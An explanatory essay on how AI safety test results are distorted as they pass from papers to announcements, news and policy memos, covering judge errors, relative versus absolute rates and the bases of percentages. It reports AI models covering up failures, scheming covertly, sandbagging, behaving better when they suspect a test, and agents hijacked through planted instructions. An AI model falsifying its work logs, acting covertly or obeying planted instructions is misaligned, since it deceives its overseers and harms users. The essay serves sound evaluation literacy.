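# How AI safety findings get distorted between papers and popular summaries

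## How an AI safety finding travels from an experiment to a headline

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the evidence comes from tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build the models run many of these tests, and government institutes, universities and independent testing firms run others. The results appear in research papers and long technical reports, which few people outside the field read. Everyone else gets a shorter version that has to leave things out, such as a company announcement, a news story, a chatbot's answer or a briefing paper.

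In an invented example, university researchers test whether Heron 2, a language model built by a company named Larkfield, will cover up a failure. They tell it to move a customer database to a new server by six o'clock and say that nothing matters more than meeting the deadline. They have rigged one of the automatic checks so that it always fails, and they have given Heron 2 no way to ask a person for help. In 88 of 100 attempts, Heron 2 reports the failed check or stops work. In the other 12, it edits the log so that the check seems to have passed.

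### The parts of a test

An evaluation, or "eval", is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distributes testing software in which every evaluation has three parts: a set of samples (the questions or situations), a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. The scenario is the invented situation with its instructions and documents, here the database job. A run is one attempt at the scenario, though *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls it a "trial", and other researchers write "sample" or "rollout".

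Testers repeat runs because a model may act differently each time it gets the same instructions. Even 100 runs leave the true rate of a behavior uncertain. The 95% confidence interval here runs from about 7% to 20%. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Suppose the database job is one of eight scenarios, each with 100 runs. In the other seven, Heron 2 tampered with records in 6 of 700 runs. The team also ran the database job on the previous model, Heron 1, which falsified the log in 10 of 100 runs, not detectably different from Heron 2's 12. If the researchers publish the eight scenarios with a fixed scoring rule, so that anyone can compare other models on them, they have made a benchmark. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues add, in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that designers often intend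 a benchmark to represent real-world use, which the Heron scenarios are not designed to do.

### How a transcript becomes a number

Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the model's outputs, the tools it used and what they returned. Someone then has to turn 100 transcripts into the figure 12. Sometimes a short program can do this by comparing the log before and after each run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end of the run. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Often, though, labelling a run takes judgement. For example, if Heron 2 deletes the failed check from the log but mentions the deletion in its closing message, someone has to decide whether that counts as a cover-up.

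A person, or a second AI model acting as judge, reads the transcript of each run and applies a written rule to mark it 1 for a bad outcome or 0 for none. The rate is the share of runs marked 1. Careful teams first check the AI judge's labels against people's. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, three annotators labelled each of 200 instances, and the researchers compared several AI judges with the majority label. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions such as file access. They did poorly at determining whether an agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log.

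A single agreement figure is a poor guide to how good a judge is. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, the judge agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, which is about as much as one could ask given that the humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. But a judge that marked every Heron 2 run harmless would agree with a perfect human on 88 of 100 transcripts while finding none of the cover-ups. This is a realistic worry, because in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the AI judge's agreement with the human labels was mostly at or near what a judge would score if it always gave the same answer.

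A judge's errors can also lean one way. The judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 mistakes labeled an unsafe response safe. It had labeled 100 of the responses safe, so 13% of those labels were wrong. If the same share of the 88 clean Heron 2 runs were mislabeled, there would be about 11 more cover-ups, nearly doubling the number found. That share may not hold in a test where bad outcomes are rarer, but a reader who sees only "93% agreement" has no reason to suspect that the judge's mistakes mostly hide unsafe responses.

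Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. It also depends on how the testers elicit the behaviour, the rule they use to score it, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

### Why testers go looking for bad behaviour

Evaluators distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes as what a model can do and what it tends to do. One success may be enough to show a capability. If Heron 2 writes a working computer virus once, it can write one. A propensity is how often a model does something and under what circumstances, so the circumstances are part of the result. It is fair to report that Heron 2 can falsify a log, but "Heron 2 falsifies logs"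 describes a habit, which the researchers measured only under a deadline they had written themselves.

Testers build the situation in which a fault is most likely to show because waiting for misbehaviour takes too long. Suppose Heron 2 falsifies a log once in 50,000 ordinary jobs. A tester who watches 100 of them will almost certainly see nothing, while customers who run ten million will end up with about 200 false logs. How often the fault occurs in ordinary use has to be measured separately, just as a crash test shows how a car holds up in a collision but not how often collisions happen.

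AI researchers and developers are fairly open about this in their own documents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, as "adversarial rather than population-representative". For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, using scenarios that let its testers target the situations they thought most telling or dangerous. The company warned that some of the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models.

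Estimating how common a behaviour will be in ordinary use takes a different kind of study. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers simulated the deployment of four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and their estimates of later misbehaviour were more accurate than those from adversarially selected data. Another weakness of invented scenarios is that a model may recognise them as tests, which can hide a risk as easily as inflate it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, list it among the faults of traditional test prompts, along with narrowness and poor resemblance to real use.

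### From the paper to the memo

The Heron paper contains everything so far: eight scenarios, the wording of the deadline, the rule for the judge, Heron 1's score. Its abstract has room for perhaps 200 words, and the researchers give the finding one sentence: "In a high-pressure scenario, Heron 2 falsified records in 12% of runs." Another specialist will read that correctly. The other seven scenarios have gone, though, and so has Heron 1. (Some studies have no comparison to lose. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely measure what the same people could have managed with an ordinary web search.)

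Larkfield, meanwhile, releases Heron 2 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and known risks. These documents are so long that *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review of one 319-page card, acknowledges skipping parts of it. Most people will therefore see only the company's announcement, in which Larkfield writes, "In independent testing, Heron 2 tampered with records in under 3% of runs." The figure is correct, since 18 of 800 runs is 2.25%, but Larkfield reached it by averaging the one scenario that produced most of the tampering with seven that produced very little.

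A journalist with an hour to spare works from the abstract and the announcement, and picks the larger number. The headline is "New AI model hides its mistakes one time in eight". Readers will probably take "one time in eight" to mean one mistake in eight during normal work, and "new" to mean that older models did not do this. "Hides" also suggests a motive, when the judge only checked a log. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, warns researchers that words suggesting mental activity imply more to the public than specialists may intend. The headline could as easily have been favourable. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A journalist working from Larkfield's text alone might have written "Independent tests clear new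 AI model".

Some weeks later a legislator's assistant asks a chatbot whether AI can be trusted with official records. The answer includes the sentence "Studies show that AI models conceal errors about 12% of the time." One study has become several, a rate across test runs has become a rate for all use, and Heron 2 has become AI models in general. The last change makes this a class-level claim, a statement about AI as a whole that rests on tests of particular models. The assistant then writes in a memo to the committee, "AI systems falsify records in one case out of eight. Agencies should not give them access to public databases." That advice may be right, but the reason given for it is 12 runs of a rigged database job. By the time the committee meets, Larkfield has replaced Heron 2 with a model that nobody has tested in the scenario.

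Real findings seldom pass through every one of these hands in order, and which stage adds the most exaggeration is a question for evidence.

### What counts as distortion

A summary distorts a study when it leads a reasonable reader to believe something the study does not support, even if every sentence in the summary is true. The chatbot's sentence is false, since no study in the story measured AI models in general. Larkfield's sentence is true and would pass a check against the paper, but it still distorts the study because a reader will conclude that Heron 2 rarely falsifies records even under pressure.

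Every summary leaves out details, such as which database software the researchers used. An omission distorts a finding only when the missing fact would change what the reader concludes.

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, collected about 800 findings from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science, each paired with a news or Twitter version that closely matched its content. Annotators looked for changes in causal claims, certainty, generality and sensational tone. In 49% of pairs, the reported version was more general than the original. Reports presented 15% of the papers' certain findings as uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain ones as certain. The percentages are rough because the annotators often disagreed, and they describe science reporting in general rather than AI safety. Still, they suggest that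 popular versions sometimes understate findings as well as overstate them.

Understated summaries deserve as much suspicion as alarming ones. The Heron experiment shows what Heron 2 sometimes does when a manager sets a deadline and writes that nothing else matters, as real managers do. A critic who dismissed the result because the test was rigged to invite trouble would be right about the rigging but would understate the finding. In a real case, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for disclosing declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

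A perfect score can mislead in the same way, and Kaur supplies the mathematics. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, and it is either a safer model or one that is twice as harmful. If the worse model would give a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the safer one by about 14. If it would do so once in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3, because even the worse model would get through all 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time. The same statement, "no harmful answers in 520 tests", is therefore good evidence about common failures but close to worthless for rare ones.

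Five facts about a test result tend to disappear first:

- The comparison rate shows whether a figure is unusual, as Heron 1's 10 in 100 does for Heron 2's 12.
- The base is the set of things the percentage counts over, in this case 100 runs of one scenario rather than 100 ordinary jobs.
- The test conditions are whatever the researchers arranged to bring the behaviour out, such as the deadline, the rigged check and the lack of anyone to ask.
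- The selection is the choice of one result from several, like the 12% from one scenario or the 2.25% from all eight.
- The model version is the exact model and the settings under which the researchers tested it, which "AI" erases completely.

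## Relative and absolute figures

Some summaries keep the comparison, such as "30 times fewer" or "12 times more likely", but omit the rates behind it. Two announcements from September 2025 used multiples like these, and only one gave the rates.

### Four measures of one change

Suppose Larkfield retrains the invented Heron 2, and the share of runs in which the model falsifies the log falls from 12% to 3%. With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, there are four common ways to express the change:

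| Measure | Formula | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 0.25, or a "fourfold reduction" |
| Relative reduction | (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀ | 75% |
| Difference in percentage points | p₀ − p₁ | 9 points |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 0.23 |

Only the difference, 0.09, is an absolute figure. Dividing 1 by 0.09 gives about 11, so the retraining prevents about one false log in every 11 runs. Medical researchers call this figure the "number needed to treat".

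Suppose instead that the rate had started at 12 in 100,000 and fallen to 3 in 100,000. Larkfield could still announce a 75% reduction, since the risk ratio is the same 0.25. But the difference would be 0.009 percentage points, or about one fewer false log in every 11,000 runs. An office that runs 500 such jobs a year would probably never see the benefit, while a bank that runs ten million would have 900 fewer false logs. Whether the change is negligible therefore depends partly on how many jobs an organization runs.

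The odds ratio is the hardest of the four to read. Odds are the number of runs in which something happens divided by the number in which it does not, so a rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio for rare outcomes but far from it for common ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, rates models' overall ability on a scale based on odds. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task.

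If a weaker model solves a task half the time, a stronger model with ten times the odds of solving it has a success rate of 91%, which is less than double. If the weaker model's success rate is 90%, the stronger model's is 99%. A reader could easily mistake "ten times the odds" for "ten times as likely", which is approximately true only on very hard tasks, for example when the success rate goes from 1% to 9%.

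### Thirty times fewer covert actions

The "30 times" comes from OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes joint work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Scheming here means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured it indirectly by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

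Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how researchers wrote a short set of rules against deception and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read the rules and reason about them before acting. The training used a narrow set of environments, all of which gave the model a reason to break rules secretly. For the much broader tests, different researchers built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, to look for faults such as sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Nobody told the models to act covertly, but the testers chose situations in which doing so would help a model reach its goal.

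| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Reduction as a multiple | about 33-fold | 29-fold |
| Difference | 12.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Covert actions left per 1,000 runs | 4 | 3 |
| Stated evaluation awareness, before and after | 2.3%, 4.5% | 0.9%, 5.5% |

The absolute difference behind this multiple is not trivial. Out of every 1,000 test runs, about 126 fewer ended in a covert action for o3 and 84 fewer for o4-mini.

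A multiple this large is sensitive to rounding, though, because it comes from dividing by a very small number. The 0.3% for o4-mini could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35% before rounding, so the reduction could be anywhere from 25-fold to 35-fold. Apollo Research also reported that after the retrained o4-mini was trained further in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo called the degradation slight, and half a percentage point is slight compared with the original 8.7%. Someone hostile to OpenAI could have written, just as accurately, that covert actions nearly tripled. On one sandbagging test, the researchers counted 0 runs in 600 before the extra training and 14 in 600 after it, an increase that can't be expressed as a multiple because it starts from zero.

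The relative change is much smaller for runs without a covert action. The share of these runs for o3 rose from 87% to 99.6%, an increase of about 14%. "Covert actions fell thirtyfold" and "clean runs rose by 14%" both correctly describe the same result, a difference of 12.6 percentage points.

Some of the improvement may come from evaluation awareness, with models behaving well because they suspect a test. After the training, both models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers added such remarks to o3's reasoning, covert actions became rarer, and when they removed the remarks, covert actions became more common.

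The absolute rates put rough limits on how much of the drop in covert actions could come from models suspecting a test. If every run in which a retrained model stated that suspicion would otherwise have ended in a covert action, those runs would account for at most 4.5 points of o3's 12.6-point drop, or about a third, and at most 5.5 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point drop, or about two thirds. Both shares are probably too high for stated suspicions, since many of those runs would have been harmless anyway. But a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and the calculation leaves those runs out. Stated awareness can rise without anti-scheming training too. It went from 2.0% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at better capabilities.

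OpenAI also tried the method on conversations chosen to resemble its real traffic, in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. This 2.2-fold reduction is much smaller than the 30-fold reduction in the scheming tests, but the drop of 17.2 percentage points is larger than either drop in those tests. OpenAI warned against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently, and admitted that it did not fully understand why the reduction was not larger. Even so, a ChatGPT user has more reason to care about the 142 deceptive conversations left in every 1,000 than about the 3 or 4 covert test runs left in every 1,000.

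Apollo concluded that the method, as studied, is not sufficient for future models. The press also avoided presenting the result as a cure. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reported the 30-fold figure, all four rates and the awareness problem. eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* gave the rates, along with OpenAI's warning that removing scheming and teaching a model to hide it look the same from outside. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* used the 30-fold figure but added that serious failures remained and that awareness had complicated the work. It probably helped that OpenAI had put the rates in brackets directly after the 30-fold figure, where journalists could easily copy them.

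### Twelve times more likely to follow an attacker

Thirteen days later CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Most readers learned of the results from NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

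Part of the evaluation tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that uses software tools on someone's behalf, for example to read email or run programs. An attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads. NIST announced that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

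In its announcement, NIST did not give either side's hijacking rate or the number of attempts. The American rate cannot be above 8.3%, because twelve times that is about 100%. Almost any lower rate is possible, so the comparison could be 96% against 8% or 1.2% against 0.1%, and a company choosing a model would want to know which.

Some rates did reach the press. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that another DeepSeek model, V3.1, produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model produced none. The danger was therefore substantial in absolute terms, and NIST would have made a stronger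 case by printing the rates. American readers would also have learned that US models obeyed the attacker in 4% of the login-code tests.

The words "on average" are also ambiguous. The two-factor rates give a ratio of about 9, which suggests that the 12 combines tasks with rather different ratios, and there is more than one way to combine them. If a second task had rates of 30% and 1%, averaging the two ratios, 9 and 30, would give about 20, while averaging the rates first and then dividing 33.5% by 2.5% would give about 13. An average of ratios gives heavy weight to tasks where the American models almost never fail, and a single task on which they never failed would make it infinite. NIST did not explain in the announcement which method CAISI had used. In earlier guidance on hijacking tests, CAISI had advised evaluators to look at the results for each task as well as the total, which is sensible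 because an agent that runs malware usually does more damage than one that sends a junk email.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the 12-times figure without any rates. It also reported, again without rates, that DeepSeek models gave "4 times as many" inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. The rates Ticong found make this difference look smaller. In one dataset, V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese state talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models. In English, the gap is two or three percentage points.

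NIST also announced that the best US model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cybersecurity, which could mean a lead of 20 percentage points or a fifth more tasks. Ticong's scores suggest the second reading. On SWE-bench Verified, a software test, DeepSeek reached 55% and the US models up to 67%, which is 12 points, or 22%, more. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the scores were 40% and 74%. That gap is 34 points, or 85%, and a writer could make it look larger by printing only the relative figure.

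NIST did publish the rates for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The ratio is again about 12, by coincidence. The US models were about 15 times as likely to refuse, at 92% against 6%, and the odds ratio for complying is 180. An advocate could pick any of these three figures, since all are arithmetically correct. The difference is 86 percentage points whether one counts answers or refusals.

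### The other model in the ratio

The size of a ratio depends as much on the comparison model as on the model in the headline. In the full report, CAISI limited the hijacking comparison to two US frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. It also tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that, like DeepSeek's, anyone can download, and found that it "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models. The word "matched" suggests that for at least one pairing of gpt-oss with a DeepSeek model, the ratio was much nearer to 1 than to 12.

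Public accounts dropped that detail as they broadened the claim. GovCon Exec wrote that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than "U.S. systems" to be hijacked, although gpt-oss is also a US system. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and MeriTalk used the phrase in its headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

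American frontier models also differ considerably from one another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest used different attacks and mostly newer models, so its rates should not be compared with those for DeepSeek. Still, a 17-fold gap between two American models is a reason to be wary of ratios that treat "U.S. models" as a single group.

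The cost claim rested on an even narrower comparison. NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable US models, but it based this on one US model and the best DeepSeek model. The US model cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks, at a similar level of performance. Axios and Ticong identified it as GPT-5-mini. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance, and acknowledged the limits of doing so.

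The pairing is reasonable for a buyer who wants V3.1's level of performance at the lowest price. It shows that at least one American model was the better bargain, which is a weaker claim than the one in the heading. The percentage also depends on which model is the baseline, since "GPT-5-mini costs 35% less" means roughly the same as "V3.1 costs 54% more".

The ranking changed when CAISI (2026) evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was cheaper than the US comparison model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Its costs ranged from 53% less to 41% more. This time CAISI explained how it chose the comparison model. It ruled out US models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It also published average costs in dollars, so readers could see how much money the percentages represented.

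Some critics rejected the 2025 evaluation altogether. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes openly available models, called it a political hit piece. He complained that CAISI had used private benchmarks that nobody else could check and had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. He also accused NIST of blurring the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers and running a downloaded model at home.

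The complaint about private benchmarks is fair. The complaint about open models is only partly fair, because CAISI did test gpt-oss. Hartford mentioned gpt-oss only to call it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", which does not fit CAISI's finding that gpt-oss, unlike DeepSeek's models, refused most malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak. He also read CAISI's cost finding as being about the price per token, when it was about the cost of completing tasks.

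More seriously, Hartford's list of what NIST "actually found" leaves out hijacking. He invited readers to run DeepSeek on their own machines and check that no data leaves, which is a good test for a hidden transmitter, something NIST's announcement had not alleged. An agent running on a private computer can still follow malicious instructions in an email. Readers who relied on Hartford would think the danger was limited to DeepSeek's servers and some loose safety training. They would be as misled as readers who thought every DeepSeek model was 12 times worse than every American one.

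CAISI's later reports meet some of these objections, though they are not a reply to Hartford. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not chosen them based on the results. However, Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine benchmarks produced the large gap between V4 and the US models. One of the three was private, and CAISI had run another only in part and estimated the rest.

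In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI charted the share of attacks that succeeded against each model, with error bars, instead of leading with a multiple. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, so a ratio would have made any model that failed even once look infinitely worse. A headline based only on that zero would also have missed the results of CAISI's subsequent automated search for new attacks on each model, which succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed US models.

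### How the format changes readers' judgements

Most of the evidence on how people respond to these formats comes from medicine. In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk* (1993), Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs, one with its benefit described in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57% chose the drug with the relative figure, and about 15% chose the other.

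The way a result is presented also sways people who control budgets. In *Evidence based purchasing* (1995), Fahey, Griffiths and Peters sent members of English health authorities four summaries of trial results. One gave the relative reduction, another the absolute reduction, another the share of patients who avoided the bad outcome, and the last the number needed to treat. Only 3 of the 140 people who replied noticed that all four summaries came from the same data. They were most willing to pay for the treatment when they were shown the relative reduction.

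Akl and colleagues pooled 35 studies for a Cochrane review, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (2011). People found relative reductions more persuasive than absolute ones and thought the benefits were larger, though they understood the two formats about equally well. That last result suggests that better explanations may not solve the problem, and it helps explain why medical reporting guidelines recommend giving both figures.

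None of these experiments used AI results, and a person reading about hijacked agents has less at stake than a patient choosing a drug. If the effect does carry over, "twelve times more likely" should alarm people more than 37% against 4%, and "30 times fewer" should reassure them more than a fall from 13% to 0.4%.

### When a ratio is the better figure

Relative figures are more informative when the absolute rates depend mainly on the test. The share of attacks that succeed against an agent depends on how good the attacks are, and the attackers a company faces may be more or less skilled than CAISI's testers. If better attacks raise every model's rate by the same proportion, the ratio between two models' rates stays the same. Medical researchers do something similar when they apply a trial's relative risk reduction to patients at higher or lower risk than those in the trial.

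The proportion does not always hold, however. CAISI's earlier guidance described an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when testers designed new attacks specifically for it. OpenAI's reduction was 30-fold in designed scenarios but 2.2-fold in ordinary conversations. Although the two measurements differ, the gap is a reason not to assume that a ratio from one setting applies in another.

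Ratios are more useful for prices. A buyer can apply a 35% saving to a budget of any size, but needs to know the number of tasks to use a saving of two cents per task. Ratios also help describe rare disasters. A rise from one in a million to two in a million is only 0.0001 percentage points, but it doubles the risk and adds a thousand expected disasters over a billion runs.

The ratio between two models' failure rates can change again when an attacker is free to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a model that gives up login codes in 4% of attempts will do so at least once in 25 attempts 64% of the time, and a model with a rate of 37% is practically certain to. The second model's rate per attempt is about nine times the first's, but an attacker who makes 25 attempts is less than twice as likely to get a code from it.

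## What a percentage is counted over

The login-code rates of 4% and 64% describe the same model. An attack succeeds in 4% of attempts, and 64% of attackers who try 25 times succeed at least once. A reader who sees only one of these rates needs to know whether it is a share of attempts or of attackers.

The same set of transcripts can give different percentages, depending on what is counted. Suppose Heron 2 took 40 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, in each of its 100 runs of the database job, and falsified the log with a single action in each of the 12 bad runs. It then falsified the log in 0.3% of its actions (12 of 4,000) and 12% of its runs (12 of 100). Heron 1 also falsified a log, so 100% of the models in the experiment did. Any of these three figures would fit the sentence "AI falsifies records some percentage of the time", because "of the time" could refer to actions,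 runs or models.

### From one action to a whole game

Let p be the chance that a model does something on a single action, so that the chance it does not is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through n actions without the behaviour is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is whatever remains:

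1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of behaving badly on each action and a game has 40 actions, it will behave badly at least once in about 87% of games (1 − 0.95^40). Even a 1% chance per action leads to bad behaviour in about 33% of games.

Real actions are rarely independent. A model's earlier actions are part of its input when it takes the next one, so a first false entry can make a second more likely. Some scenarios are also far more likely than others to produce the behaviour, and a game may end as soon as it occurs, which prevents repeats. Converting between a rate per action and a rate per game therefore requires knowing how the bad actions cluster. Suppose 100 games of 40 actions contain 200 bad actions, a rate of 5% per action. The rate per game is also 5% if all 200 fall in five games, but it is 100% if every game contains two.

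### Twenty nuclear games out of 21

The best-known AI safety percentage of early 2026 was a rate per game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

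On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the numbers Payne had assigned to them, which ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Pulling all forces back to their starting positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

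Payne reported tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or above in 20 of the 21. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, since neither side went past 125 in its 40 turns.

The share of individual choices is much lower. Payne wrote that the models chose to pull back to their starting positions 45 times, or 6.9% of all choices, which implies about 650 choices. That fits two sides each choosing on 329 turns. He also counted 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. This count leaves out each side's last choice in each game, 42 in all, so the total number of choices at 450 or above is between 28 and 70.

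| Counted over | Total | Reached 450 or above | Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | about 650 | 28 to 70 (4% to 11%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Sides (one player in one game) | 42 | 32 (76%) | 1 (2%) |
| Games | 21 | 20 (95%) | 1 (5%) |
| Models | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) |

The figure for sides comes from Payne's rates for each model. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games (12 of 14), Gemini in 79% (11 of 14) and GPT-5.2 in 64% (9 of 14), counting both sides of each self-play game.

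An average game had about 31 choices. If the choices had been independent, a 9% chance of going nuclear on each would have been enough to produce the 95%.

The 95% rate per game is as real as the 4% to 11% rate per choice. One nuclear strike is enough to make a crisis nuclear, so a government that wants to know how such crises end should look at the rate per game. The rate per choice also gives the most weight to the longest games, which tend to be the quiet ones. The GPT-5.2 game without a strike, for example, supplied 80 of the 650 choices, or about 12%. Someone deciding whether to take advice from one particular model would want the rate per side, separately for games with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games, so its overall rate of 64% doesn't describe either kind of game.

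The choice of games can matter even more than the choice of base. The defence magazine War on the Rocks published an account of other simulated crises in which the models kept finding ways out of the crisis until the designers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

Payne's category for tactical use covers every option from 450 upwards, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before the nuclear threshold had been crossed. If no strike followed in one of those games, fewer than 20 games would have had an actual nuclear explosion.

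### How the 95% changed its base

Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly counted the percentage over games, and its headline included "20 out of 21 matches". Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) replaced games with time. A reader could easily conclude that the models chose nuclear weapons in 19 out of 20 decisions, when the true figure was at most about one in nine. The story below that headline gave the figure as "95% of the scenarios he designed", which is impossible because Payne designed seven scenarios, and 95% of seven isn't a whole number. New Scientist's headline, which Slashdot repeated as *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, had no number but also suggested repeated strikes.

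Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* erred in the other direction, reporting tactical use in "approximately 75%" of games. That is close to the share of sides that reached 450, and also to Payne's figure of 76% for games in which someone threatened a strategic strike.

King's College London's own press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is confusing for a similar reason. Its headline is about signalling, which is only a threat. The text calls crossing the tactical threshold "less common", then quotes Payne as saying that tactical use occurred in 95% of games. These statements can all be true. Both sides signalled in 95% of games, and at least one side reached 450 in 95% of games. Signalling was still more common when counted by side, because 41 of 42 sides signalled and 32 reached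 450.

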